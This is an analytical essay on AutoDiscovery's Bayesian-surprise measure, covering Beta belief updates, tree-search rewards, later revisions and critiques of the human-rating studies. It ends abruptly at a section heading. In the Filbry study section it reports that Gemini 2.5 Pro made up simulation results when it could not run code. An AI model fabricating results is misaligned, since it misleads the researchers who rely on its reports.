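In information theory, "surprisal" means the negative logarithm of an event's probability, whereas in AutoDiscovery it means a sufficiently large change in belief. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* illustrates the difference between information-theoretic surprisal and Bayesian surprise with a television that shows only static. Every pattern of random dots is extremely improbable, so each new frame has a huge information-theoretic surprisal. But once viewers realise that the channel is dead, further frames teach them nothing, and their Bayesian surprise falls to almost zero.

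### From thirty answers to a belief

AutoDiscovery starts from a dataset and a description of it. One language-model agent proposes an analysis, and another writes a hypothesis that predicts the outcome. The system then collects 30 true-or-false answers about the hypothesis from GPT-4o, with no results in the prompt. Other agents write the code, run it, and check the analysis against the plan. The system then adds the results to the prompt and collects another 30 answers.

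The next step turns these answers into two belief distributions. Let $\theta$ be the probability that the data support the hypothesis, $n$ the number of answers in each round, and $k_{\text{prior}}$ and $k_{\text{post}}$ the numbers of "true" answers before and after the evidence. Agarwal and colleagues use Beta distributions, which are curves over the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters that act like votes for and against:

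$$\text{before: } \mathrm{Beta}(1+k_{\text{prior}},\; 1+n-k_{\text{prior}})$$

$$\text{after: } \mathrm{Beta}(1+k_{\text{prior}}+k_{\text{post}},\; 1+2n-k_{\text{prior}}-k_{\text{post}})$$

The mean of a Beta distribution is the share of votes in favour, counting one extra vote on each side to represent complete ignorance at the start. The second distribution keeps the old votes and adds the new ones, so its mean lies about halfway between the two rounds' shares of "true" answers.

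The update treats the model's answers as independent observations, like coin tosses, but thirty answers from one model are not thirty independent pieces of evidence. Collecting 300 answers per round would make the curves much narrower, and the KL divergence between them much larger, for the same experiment.

A large divergence is not enough for a surprisal. The mean must also move from one side of 0.5 to the other. Writing $\mu$ for the means,

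$$S = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } (\mu_{\text{post}}-0.5)(\mu_{\text{prior}}-0.5) \le 0 \text{ and } \mu_{\text{post}} \ne \mu_{\text{prior}},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Three invented cases with $n = 30$ show how this works. The divergences use natural logarithms.

| "True" before | "True" after | Mean before | Mean after | KL divergence | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 7.6 | Yes |
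| 29 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 13.8 | No |
| 16 | 13 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.2 | Yes |

In the first case, Beta(25, 7) becomes Beta(28, 34) and the mean falls below 0.5. In the second, the model again gives 3 "true" answers after the evidence, but Beta(30, 2) becomes Beta(33, 29) and the mean stays just above 0.5. The second change is therefore not counted as a surprise, even though the initial belief was firmer, the evidence was equally contrary, the mean moved further and the divergence is nearly twice as large. The third belief was close to a coin toss and barely moved, yet it counts as much as the first.

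Under this rule, a belief that leans towards "true" counts as overturned only if the "true" answers in both rounds add up to 30 or fewer. If all 30 answers were "true" beforehand, all 30 must be "false" afterwards. If exactly 15 were "true", any result except another 15 counts as overturning the belief, whichever way the evidence points. The size of the KL divergence, which gives the method its name, does not affect the count.

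### Surprisals as a reward for search

AutoDiscovery uses $S$ as the reward in Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Each node of the tree is a tested hypothesis, and its children are hypotheses that the model proposed after seeing the results along that branch. The search repeatedly selects a promising node, generates a new hypothesis from it, runs the test, and passes the resulting 1 or 0 back up the branch. To choose between nodes it uses the score

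$$\mathrm{UCT}(H) = \frac{\text{surprisals at or below } H}{N(H)} + C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(\text{parent})}{N(H)}},$$

where $N$ counts visits and $C$ is a constant. The first term favours branches that have produced surprisals, and the second favours branches that the search has neglected. Suppose that one branch has produced 20 surprisals in 40 visits and its neighbour 4 in 10, with 50 visits to their parent and $C = 1$. The first branch scores 0.50 + 0.44 = 0.94 and the second scores 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28, so the search goes to the second despite its lower success rate.

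Agarwal and colleagues compared this tree search with simpler strategies on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, allowing 500 tests per run. Tree search found 5% to 29% more surprisals than the others and came first on 17 of the datasets. It is therefore good at finding results that change GPT-4o's answers, but the comparison can't show that those results are worth finding, because GPT-4o supplied both the reward and the final count.

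### What changed in February 2026

In February 2026 the researchers published a list of revisions, several of which repair faults in how the first version measured belief.

The first fault is in the yes-or-no question. Suppose a model's belief in a hypothesis is 0.75. If it answered "true" 75% of the time, thirty answers would recover that belief fairly well. But a model that must choose between two words may choose the more likely one nearly every time, and thirty "true" answers give a mean of 0.97. The sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favors its more likely outputs, adds to the problem. At the temperature of 0.7 used in the original experiments, a 75% chance of answering "true" becomes about 83%.

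The revised system therefore offers five answers, counting "definitely false" as 0 votes, "maybe false" as 0.25, "uncertain" as 0.5, "maybe true" as 0.75 and "definitely true" as 1. Thirty answers of "maybe true" now produce a mean of 0.73.

A sixth option, "cannot comment", separates a lack of information from conflicting evidence. A model that has learned good arguments on both sides can answer "uncertain" 30 times, which gives Beta(16, 16), a fairly narrow curve around 0.5. A model that has no information on the subject can abstain 30 times, which leaves the flat Beta(1, 1). If the evidence then adds the equivalent of 24 "true" and 6 "false" votes, the mean rises from 0.5 to only 0.65 in the first case, but to 0.78 in the second.

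Agarwal and colleagues also replaced the KL divergence with the distance between the two means, which they found sufficient and easier to interpret. They replaced the 1-or-0 reward with one that grows with that distance, because the old reward gave the search no signal from a result just below the threshold. If the distance alone sets the reward, the three cases above fall in a more sensible order. The belief that started at 0.94 gets the highest reward, with a shift of 0.41, followed by the one that started at 0.78, with a shift of 0.33, and the one that started near 0.5, with a shift of 0.05.

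Finally, whether a result counts as surprising depends partly on the evidence weight $w$, a user setting that multiplies the votes collected after the experiment. The original method weighted both rounds equally, although a researcher may trust a large dataset more than a model's first impression. With $w = 2$, the belief that started at 0.94 would fall to 0.39 instead of 0.53 and would count as a surprisal even under the old rule.

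The largest possible shift also depends on the settings, so the revised system divides each shift by that maximum. With 30 answers, equal weights and a flat starting point, the maximum is about 0.70. It occurs when the model first gives only four or five answers, all in the same direction, abstains from the rest, and then reverses completely. A model that gives 30 firm answers and then reverses completely moves only from 0.97 to 0.50, so the revised system still penalizes firm beliefs, though less than before.

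An example from the public release shows how much the settings matter. *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (Allen Institute for AI, 2026) describes a search of breast cancer data that found that patients with mutations in the gene PIK3CA had fewer mutations in TP53 than expected by chance. The model's mean belief rose from 0.50 to 0.82. Under the original formula, a neutral belief based on a full set of answers could rise only to 0.75, even if every later answer was "true", so the published shift probably reflects abstentions, a higher evidence weight or a different way of averaging.

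### Whether a model can update its own beliefs

The Beta formula combines the two rounds of answers because the researchers did not trust the model to combine old beliefs with new evidence itself. They tested this with the hypothesis "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan", in which GPT-4o's belief was 0.96. When they put 25 supporting and 25 contradicting statements in the prompt, the model's belief fell to 0.51, about what the balanced evidence alone would suggest. The Beta formula, which averages the two rounds, gave 0.74.

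The drop is large, though it comes from one hypothesis and one model, and it shows that the second round of answers can reflect the prompt alone. It is less clear that 0.74 is the right value. If the 50 statements are equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false, Bayes' rule leaves the belief at 0.96. The formula instead gives a compromise between the two rounds, which depends on the weight that the designers chose.

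Newer models may not need the formula. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, built fictional worlds in which a model had to identify a protein from a series of experiments. The prompt stated every relevant probability, so the researchers could calculate the correct belief after each result. Models without a reasoning mode, which had to answer at once, soon drifted far from the correct belief. On average, their final probability for the correct protein was more than 0.3 below that of a program that applied Bayes' rule. With reasoning switched on, the newer models came close to the exact answer. In a harder version that needed numerical simulation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it could not run code, but matched the Bayesian program when it could.

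If a model reasons well, AutoDiscovery's formula counts the model's earlier belief twice, because its answers after seeing the evidence already take that belief into account and the formula then adds the earlier votes. However, real datasets don't come with a list of the relevant probabilities, and even a model that applies Bayes' rule perfectly can start from a poor belief.

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models' beliefs are consistent by asking three models for the probabilities of related events, such as mutually exclusive outcomes. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the answers broke a basic law of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and law. When they asked the questions in a single chat, the two newer models made few such errors. AutoDiscovery elicits a belief about each hypothesis separately, so it is exposed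 to the inconsistency found across separate chats. For example, a model might give both a hypothesis and its opposite a probability of 0.7. If AutoDiscovery tests both and the data clearly favor one, the model has to reverse its belief in the other, and the resulting surprisal comes from the inconsistency.

### Surprises that earlier results had already implied

In the original method, the model's belief before each test does not reflect what the search has already found. Suppose a test overturns the expectation that richer people in a survey weigh less. The search may then propose the same hypothesis for men, women and people over 40, and each test can count as another surprisal. A scientist who had seen the first result would be less surprised by each later result.

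Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, corrected this by showing the model earlier findings before asking for its belief. They call the result non-stationary surprisal:

$$S_{\text{NS}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |\mu_{\text{post}} - \mu_{\text{informed}}| \ge 0.3,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\mu_{\text{informed}}$ is the mean belief given the earlier findings. Here the means are plain averages of the model's answers, and a belief no longer has to cross 0.5. The version that worked best showed the model the 25 earlier hypotheses most similar in meaning to the new one, along with how well the evidence supported each. Showing it every earlier finding cost over eight times as many tokens in a longer run and worked slightly less well.

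On five datasets with 200 tests per run, the average number of surprisals fell from 85.1 to 53.3, about 37%. The researchers call the lost surprisals spurious, but 37% is the net drop. The earlier findings removed 53.5% of the original surprisals and, when they misled the model, created new ones equal to 16% of the original number. The method also counts any change that brings the earlier belief closer to the later one as an improvement, so the 37% doesn't independently measure how many findings were redundant.

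A small study with experts in neuroscience and social science gives some outside support. The experts saw each hypothesis with the five most similar earlier ones and their outcomes, and they changed their initial belief in about half of the cases. Among hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had classed as surprising, they judged the earlier findings informative for 13 of 44 in neuroscience (29.54%) and 8 of 32 in social science (25%). With so few hypotheses, the true rates could plausibly lie between about 13% and 44%. An earlier finding can also be informative without implying the new one. The paper's appendix on the study is still a placeholder, so it is unclear how many experts took part.

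Using the corrected surprisal as the reward did not change how many non-stationary surprisals the search found, probably because the reward only influences which node the search expands. The system then picks at random from the untried hypotheses at that node, which may include many variations on an old result.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore changed how the system picks hypotheses. A filter drops a candidate if earlier findings shift the model's belief in it by more than 0.2, on the grounds that those findings already largely settle the question. Among the remaining candidates, the system prioritizes the one least similar to what it has already tested. It also removes near-duplicates during the search instead of afterwards. In runs of 500 tests, these changes together raised the number of non-stationary surprisals by 30.62%, or about 41 per run. Removing duplicates accounts for roughly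 half of the gain, since the full method beat a standard search with the same duplicate check by only 13.37%.

The improvement is partly built into the measure, because the filter and the final count use the same model and the same retrieved findings. The filter can also discard valuable tests. If five results suggest that another hypothesis is almost certainly true, finding it false would be the greatest possible surprise, but the filter removes it before anyone tests it. The researchers acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting under stronger or conflicting evidence.

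### Reading beliefs from output probabilities

Sampling answers shows only indirectly what a model expects. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and researchers with access to these probabilities can read them directly. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (Gong and Castro Fernandez, 2025) uses them to measure a model's beliefs about correlations. The paper deals with a system that finds thousands of correlations between variables in public data, most of them as unremarkable as the link between temperature and ice cream sales.

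The method describes two variables to GPT-4o and asks for their correlation. A number such as −0.69 consists of several tokens, and the model gives probabilities to alternatives at each position. The program combines the likeliest alternatives into complete numbers $r_j$, multiplies the token probabilities to get each number's probability $p_j$, and rescales these to add up to 1. It then replaces each number with a bell curve and adds the curves together:

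$$f(r) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_j p_j\, e^{-(r-r_j)^2/(2\sigma^2)}, \qquad -1 \le r \le 1.$$

Here $Z$ makes the total area 1 and $\sigma$ sets the width of the curves. A correlation is surprising if $f$ is low at the observed value. Suppose the model puts all its probability on a correlation of 0.7 between temperature and ice cream sales, and the data show 0.8. With $\sigma = 0.4$, the curve's height at 0.8 is 1.25. If the model puts all its probability on 0.5 for household income and house prices, and the data show −0.2, the height at −0.2 is 0.24. A flat curve, which represents no expectation, would have a height of 0.5 everywhere.

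This is surprise in the information-theoretic sense, applied to a probability density. It measures how unexpected an observation was and doesn't require a second round of answers. It also captures the size of an effect, which a true-or-false question does not.

The width has to come from data because the model estimates its own uncertainty poorly. When Gong and Castro Fernandez asked GPT-4o for a mean and a standard deviation, it gave a standard deviation of 0.1 in 74% of cases. It did the same for 46 of 50 pairs of variables whose names were random strings. Ranges that should have contained 95% of the true correlations contained only 49.1%, so many ordinary results would have looked surprising. The researchers chose a width of 0.4 by testing widths on 300 known correlations, which raised the coverage to 89.2% on 2,096 others. On those 2,096, the curve's peak had the right sign 78.8% of the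 time and differed from the true correlation by 0.26 on average.

They also tested whether low values of $f$ pick out correlations that experts care about. The researchers mixed 100 random correlations with 15 that experts had earlier flagged, in data from the city of Chicago, as worth forming a hypothesis about. Eight of the ten most surprising correlations were flagged ones. The average rank of a flagged correlation was 21.5, compared with 58 for a random order and 95.4 for a ranking by strength. The result is encouraging, but the test was small, and four of the 15 flagged correlations concern the same idea, that bicycle stations are more common in wealthy areas. The flagged correlations would also be far harder to find in the full collection of 40,538.

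### Whose surprise, and at what

This definition gives the surprise score a precise meaning. The score is the change in a particular model's answers about a hypothesis when a particular result is added to the prompt.

This definition measures surprise to the language model, however, which may differ from surprise to the people reading the results. Gong and Castro Fernandez point out that a model can have more knowledge than the experts and rate a correlation they would find insightful as unsurprising, or misinterpret a familiar relationship and flag it as surprising. What counts as surprising will also change with a new model trained on different data, or with a different prompt. Ai2, for example, invites users to describe their context to seed the system's beliefs. Agarwal and colleagues call surprise to the model only a proxy for novelty to humans, even though their human raters were also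 surprised by about two-thirds of the results that surprised the model.

The formula does not include importance. A sensible model would start with a belief near 0.5 that patients in the odd-numbered rows of a table are older on average than those in the even-numbered rows. The data would then move that belief close to 0 or 1, a large change about a fact that nobody needs. Itti and Baldi's observer does not stay surprised by static because its beliefs are about models of the world. AutoDiscovery forms a separate belief about each hypothesis, so facts that are merely unpredictable can again score highly.

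Errors can also score highly, because faulty code can produce results that contradict what is already known. Two annotators from AutoDiscovery's team checked 175 tests on one dataset and found that about 98% carried out the planned experiment faithfully. At that rate, a run of 500 tests would include about ten faulty ones, and selecting for surprise may concentrate them among the findings. At the usual 5% significance level, 500 tests on pure noise would also produce about 25 positive results by chance.

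In *DiSARM*, Liu and Kashima (2026) measured how much less reliable a model's rules become when it looks for surprising ones. They gave samples of shopping data to GPT-5.1 and asked for rules of the form "customers who buy A also buy B", using either a standard prompt or one that asked for rules that were not obvious. They had another model rate how surprising each rule was from 1 to 5, and they checked each rule on purchases they had held back. Their own system, DiSARM, finds rules by conventional statistics, tests them on separate data, and only then has a model rate how surprising they are.

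| Dataset | Standard prompt: surprise / rules confirmed | Surprise prompt: surprise / rules confirmed | DiSARM: surprise / rules confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instacart | 1.0 / 98% | 3.4 / 44% | 2.0 / 100% |
| Retail | 1.6 / 62% | 4.3 / 10% | 2.8 / 74% |
| Groceries | 1.0 / 84% | 4.0 / 2% | 1.6 / 84% |

Some of the rules that failed may be true but apply too rarely to confirm. On the two smaller datasets, a typical rule from the surprise prompt applied to only two or three of the held-back purchases. DiSARM's rules were much more reliable but much less surprising than those the model produced when asked for surprises.

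## What human raters said about ideas found with four different rewards

AutoDiscovery's search can use any reward that gives each hypothesis a number, so its designers could replace Bayesian surprise with a model's direct judgment and compare the results. In *Open-ended Scientific Discovery via Bayesian Surprise*, which introduced the system, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) ran the search with four rewards and paid people to rate the hypotheses it found. Few other studies compare automatic scores for surprise, interestingness and utility and also collect human ratings of the same three qualities.

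### Four searches and one questionnaire

One search used Bayesian surprise as its reward, which is the change in a model's answers about a hypothesis after it has seen the results. For each of the other three, the researchers repeatedly asked the model a single yes-or-no question and used the share of "yes" answers as the reward. In one search they asked, "Is this hypothesis interesting to you?" In the other two, they asked about utility and directly about surprise.

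The raters came from Prolific, the recruitment website that Mishra and colleagues also used. They lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, spoke fluent English, and held a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics and statistics, computing, engineering or the natural sciences. Three people rated each hypothesis, and each person rated a set of 20 for a planned $16.68 an hour. The median session took 20 minutes, or at most a minute per hypothesis.

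Each rater first read about the dataset, chose one of five levels of familiarity with it and its field, and stated how confident they were in that choice. Raters then saw the hypotheses one at a time, each with four sliders from 0 (false) through 0.5 (unsure) to 1 (true). They used the first slider to record how strongly they believed the hypothesis, and the next two to record whether knowing if it was true could be useful to them and to the scientific community, respectively. They used the last to record whether they found the hypothesis interesting.

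Asking about usefulness twice is a good idea because it makes clear who would benefit. However, the results include only one utility figure per reward, and the researchers don't explain whether it comes from one slider or is the average of both.

### A large difference in surprise

The hypotheses came from four datasets. The table gives the average human surprisal for each reward, split by how familiar the raters said they were with the data. The last row gives the agreement between raters.

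| Reward used in the search | Low familiarity | Medium familiarity | High familiarity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Direct LLM surprisal | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| LLM interestingness | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| LLM utility | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| *Agreement between raters* | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.71 | not given |

At face value, Bayesian surprise did far better than the other rewards, with a human surprisal figure more than three times that of the next best. Asking the model directly about surprise gave the lowest figure. Raters' familiarity with the subject made little difference, which is some evidence that the results didn't surprise only people who knew nothing about it, although raters assessed their own familiarity.

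What the numbers measure is less clear. Measuring a change in belief requires two belief ratings, but the published questionnaire collects only one per hypothesis and has no question about surprise. Perhaps the researchers compared each rater's belief with the outcome of the experiment. In that case, a rater who put the slider at 0.8 for "older applicants are refused mortgages more often" would count as surprised if the data contradicted the claim.

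That would be a reasonable measure of mistaken expectations, but raters who tend to agree with plausible statements would inflate it. Agarwal and colleagues found that when GPT-4o's beliefs were overturned, they moved from "supported" to "unsupported" more often than the reverse. A rater who leaned towards "true" on every plausible hypothesis would therefore count as surprised by most of the results that had surprised the model.

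#### Which hypotheses the raters saw

The researchers describe the rated hypotheses as "LLM surprisal hypotheses" pooled from the searches with all four rewards. Taken literally, this means that every rated hypothesis had overturned the model's belief, whichever reward the search used. If all four groups passed the same test, it is hard to see why people found 67% of the hypotheses in one group surprising but only 11% to 21% in each of the other three.

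The reward probably influences the search too weakly to explain such a gap. In the main experiments, tree search found at most 29% more surprisals than a strategy that generated every hypothesis independently and so didn't use the reward.

The gap could instead arise because the figures cover different sets of results. The 0.67 may cover only results that surprised the model, while the other three figures cover every hypothesis their searches tested. If a quarter of those hypotheses had surprised the model, and people were surprised by two-thirds of that quarter and by nothing else, the average would be 0.17, well within the reported range. This is a guess. If it is right, the table still suggests that results which change GPT-4o's beliefs often surprise people too, but it doesn't show that Bayesian surprise guides a search better than the other rewards, because it compares a filtered group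 with three unfiltered ones.

#### Smaller uncertainties

The overall figure of 0.67 for Bayesian surprise is higher than all three subgroup figures (0.64, 0.66 and 0.62). An average of the groups can't exceed the highest group, and rounding could explain the difference only if nearly all the ratings came from people with medium familiarity. The researchers may have calculated the overall figure differently, for instance by taking the majority verdict of each trio of raters. But that would tend to raise high figures and lower low ones, and the other three overall figures look like ordinary averages. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison between rewards.

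The size of the study is also uncertain. The paper gives the number of hypotheses as 1,620 in one place and "500+" in another, and Ai2 also put it at more than 500 when it announced the system. The 1,620 may be the number of ratings, since 540 hypotheses with three raters each would produce exactly that many.

The researchers don't name the statistic behind the agreement figures of 0.51 to 0.71. For another check in the same paper they used Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement. The figures are respectable if they are AC1 values too, but poor if they are simply the share of rater pairs who gave the same verdict. With equal numbers of hypotheses per reward, about 28% of all verdicts would be "surprised", and two people giving random verdicts at that rate would agree 59% of the time.

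### Almost no difference in interestingness and utility

The ratings of the other two qualities hardly depended on the reward.

| Reward used in the search | Average human utility | Average human interestingness |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Direct LLM surprisal | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| LLM interestingness | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| LLM utility | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Hypotheses found with the direct surprisal reward were rated the most interesting and the most useful, ahead of those found by rewarding interestingness or utility itself, but the margins could easily be due to chance. If the average ratings of individual hypotheses have a standard deviation of 0.2, two groups of equal quality would often differ by up to 0.05 with 135 hypotheses per reward. Even with 405 per reward, which is what a total of 1,620 hypotheses would give, they would often differ by up to 0.03, the full range of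 the interestingness column.

Agarwal and colleagues discuss this result under the heading "Interestingness and utility lack clear semantics." They suggest that the two qualities are hard to elicit from people because they are subjective. They therefore think automatic versions of such ill-defined measures are unlikely to be useful for guiding an open-ended search.

The table does show a lack of discriminant validity. If the interestingness reward measured something distinct, the search that used it should have received higher interestingness ratings from humans than the searches that used the surprise or utility reward. A reader could not tell from the second table which reward was which. The researchers attribute this failure to the meaning of the words, but the result depends on the reward, the search, the hypotheses, the raters and the questions together.

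If interestingness is subjective, as the researchers suggest, different people should give the same hypothesis different ratings. The table can't be used to test this because the researchers report agreement between raters only for surprisal. An average of 0.74 for interestingness could mean that all three raters put their sliders near 0.74 every time, or that some answered 1 and others 0, with no two sharing a taste. It could also mean that all the raters agreed that about three-quarters of the hypotheses were interesting and the rest were dull, in which case the word would have had a clear meaning for them.

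Some evidence from other settings suggests that people share a meaning for these words. Gangloff found substantial common taste in the theorems that mathematicians single out, and Mishra and colleagues found that two halves of a group of paid participants largely agreed on which competition problems were interesting. Research hypotheses may be harder to judge than theorems or competition problems.

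### Why equal averages leave the correlation open

Agarwal and colleagues write that Bayesian surprise and all the other rewards clearly correlate with human ratings of interestingness and utility. But the table contains only averages for four groups, and a correlation requires an automatic score and a human rating for each hypothesis. To show the difference, the invented example below has two judges score six hypotheses from two searches.

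| Hypothesis | Found by | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search one | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 2 | Search one | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Search one | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 4 | Search two | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 5 | Search two | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 6 | Search two | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

People give both searches an average score of 0.75. Judge A's scores correlate perfectly with theirs, and Judge B ranks the hypotheses in exactly the reverse of people's order. A table of the two searches' average scores would look the same for either judge.

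The general rule splits the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, into two parts. If $a$ is the automatic score, $h$ the human rating and $g$ the search that found the hypothesis,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(a,h) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(a,h \mid g)\big]}_{\text{within searches}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}\big(\bar a_g,\bar h_g\big)}_{\text{between searches}},$$

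where $\bar a_g$ and $\bar h_g$ are the averages for each search. Because the human averages are almost equal, the second part is close to zero. The first part could be large, zero or negative, and it determines whether a judge can pick the better of two hypotheses from the same search.

Equal averages do carry some information, because a search that chases a valid score should end up with better hypotheses. If the search raises the score by $k$ standard deviations, and the score correlates with human ratings at $r$, the average human rating should rise by roughly

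$$\Delta \bar h = r\,k\,\sigma_h,$$

where $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the human ratings. With $\sigma_h = 0.2$ and a search that raises the score by half a standard deviation, a correlation of 0.5 would lift the human average by 0.05, and a correlation of 0.2 would lift it by only 0.02. The results therefore make it unlikely that a highly valid score strongly influenced the search. They are compatible with a modestly valid score, or with a good score that barely influenced the search. Telling these apart would require knowing how far each search raised its own reward, which the published tables don't include.

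### Other explanations for the flat ratings

The simplest alternative explanation is that the questions were easy to answer with "yes". Raters had to decide whether knowing the truth *could* be useful to the scientific community, and almost anything could be. They could also call a hypothesis interesting without having to choose it over another. All eight averages lie between 0.73 and 0.80, well above the "unsure" mark, as this explanation predicts. Raters needn't have been confused about what the words mean, because even someone with a precise idea of usefulness would agree that most testable claims could be useful to somebody.

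The hypotheses may also have been too similar in quality. If the pool contained only results that had surprised the model, the researchers had removed the unsurprising ones before anyone rated them. Such selection weakens correlations. For example, a correlation of 0.5 between a score and human interest among all hypotheses falls to about 0.28 in a pool where the score has half its usual spread. Whatever their reward, all the searches also used an experiment generator whose prompt encourages creative proposals and recommends studying subsets of the data to create a "unique interesting context". The researchers added no deliberately dull hypotheses for comparison.

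The raters' backgrounds are a third possible explanation. Agarwal and colleagues call them domain experts, while Ai2 describes them as annotators with STEM degrees. The system's datasets cover biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, but the screening did not accept degrees in economics, business or the social sciences. An engineer can understand a hypothesis about household savings without knowing whether economists settled it decades ago or would be excited to see it tested. A rater without that knowledge might sensibly give every reasonable-sounding hypothesis about 0.75. The researchers split the surprisal ratings by raters' familiarity with the subject but did not do this for the other two ratings, so it is unclear whether people who knew the subject made finer distinctions on those.

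Raters may also have missed the most interesting information. In the published questionnaire, they see a hypothesis and say whether they believe it, apparently without seeing the result. Ai2 argues that results which shift expectations are often more interesting than results which confirm them. Suppose the hypothesis is that people with more education save more, and the data show the opposite. The reversal might be fascinating, but a rater who sees only the hypothesis will find that hypothesis commonplace. The questionnaire didn't test Ai2's argument, so the flat ratings don't contradict it.

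Finally, changing the reward may have had little effect on the hypotheses. The reward affects which branch of the search tree the system extends, but the same language model writes the hypotheses in every case. When Agarwal and colleagues later replaced one form of surprisal with another and kept the rest of the search the same, the diversity of the hypotheses stayed about the same. The two forms of surprisal are closely related, so this is only indirect evidence about replacing surprise with interestingness. The large gap in human surprisal would be strong evidence against this explanation if all four figures covered comparable hypotheses, but it is uncertain whether they did.

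The wording of the questions and the narrow pool seem the most likely causes, since both are visible in the study's design and either one alone could make the averages similar. The researchers' own explanation may still be partly right, because a vague word makes it easier to answer "yes" to everything.

### A study that could separate the explanations

A better study would include deliberately dull hypotheses without telling the raters. Some could be obvious, such as "people with higher incomes pay more income tax", and others pointless, such as "people whose survey number ends in 7 are taller". If these also scored 0.75 for interestingness, the problem would be the question. Mishra and colleagues used the sum 28 + 13 for a similar purpose. The study would also include hypotheses that did not change the model's beliefs and some from a search that ignored the reward.

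Each set of 20 should mix hypotheses from all the searches, but Agarwal and colleagues don't say whether theirs did. If a set came from a single search, a rater might unconsciously compare its hypotheses with one another and rate the best of a poor set as highly as the best of a good one. This would bring the averages for different searches closer together.

Raters should state their belief before and after seeing the result, and say directly whether the result surprised them. They should also rate interestingness both times. Some should rate a few hypotheses again weeks later, because no judge could match the ratings of a person who gives the same hypothesis 0.9 and then 0.4. Specialists in the dataset's field should rate the same hypotheses as the general STEM raters. In a later study, the team recruited experts in neuroscience and social science, for 50 hypotheses in each field, but collected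 their beliefs rather than their views on interestingness or utility.

Asking raters to choose the three hypotheses out of 20 that they would follow up first would keep them from answering "yes" to everything. This question fits the purpose of AutoDiscovery, which turns large datasets into starting points for new lines of inquiry, according to The AI Economy's *Ai2’s AutoDiscovery Uses AI to Find Hidden Hypotheses in Big Data*. It also gives raters a specific purpose to judge by, which the word "interesting" leaves open.

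The most important change is to give every hypothesis all four automatic scores, regardless of which search found it, and to correlate each score with each human rating. A valid interestingness score should correlate with human ratings of interestingness, and more strongly than the surprise and utility scores do. If all the scores predict all the ratings equally well, they probably reflect a single quality, such as plausibility or good writing.

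The competing explanations predict different results:

| If the flat averages arose because ... | the new study should find that ... |
|---|---|
| the words have no shared meaning | raters repeat their own ratings fairly well but disagree with one another, even within a field |
| the questions invite a "yes" | dull hypotheses also get high ratings, and forced choices separate them from the rest |
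| the pool was too uniform | dull hypotheses get low ratings, and correlations rise when the pool is wider |
| the raters lacked knowledge of the field | specialists spread their ratings more widely and agree with one another, while other raters do not |
| the rewards barely changed the search | scores correlate with ratings for individual hypotheses, but each search has raised its own score only slightly |

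Several of these could be true at once, and the design would also show that. For example, specialists might agree with one another about interestingness while every group called almost everything useful.

The analysis of individual hypotheses may not need new raters. If the original study covered 540 hypotheses, and the researchers kept the ratings and can compute the missing automatic scores, they could distinguish a correlation as small as 0.1 from chance. Collecting three new ratings for each hypothesis would cost about $450 at the original rate of pay, before the website's fees, though specialists would charge more.

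## How far experts agree with each other and with themselves

Even a study that computes every automatic score for every hypothesis has to compare those scores with human ratings, which also contain errors. A rater may misread an idea, be in a generous mood, or not know the earlier work. Large errors of this kind will make an excellent automatic judge look mediocre, and can also make a mediocre one look as good as the human raters it would replace.

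### The limit that noisy ratings impose

Treat each rating as a true value plus a random error. The reliability of a set of ratings is then the share of their variance that comes from the true values, so error-free ratings have a reliability of 1 and pure noise has 0. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors, a study will on average observe the correlation

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{\rho_{\text{judge}}\;\rho_{\text{human}}}\,,$$

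where the two $\rho$ are the reliabilities. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. Suppose a judge's true correlation with expert opinion is 0.8, its own reliability is 0.9 and the experts' is 0.3. The study will observe about 0.42, and a reader who doesn't know the reliabilities may conclude that the judge is poor.

The judge's reliability is the easier one to improve. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on answers to general prompts, sampling each rating ten times. One rating in five, and often more, differed from the model's own most frequent score. A system can average many runs for little money. Human raters cost more, but averaging helps them in the same way, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ raters:

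$$\rho_k = \frac{k\,\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\,\rho_1}.$$

If one rater has a reliability of 0.3, three raters reach 0.56 and ten reach 0.81.

Many studies report pairwise accuracy instead of a correlation. When two sets of scores jointly follow a bell curve and correlate at $r$, the conversion is

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}.$$

The difference between two ideas' scores on one scale also correlates at $r$ with the difference on the other. The formula gives the chance that both scales rank the same idea higher, which is 50% for a correlation of 0, 67% for 0.5 and 100% for 1.

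### What 61% agreement allows

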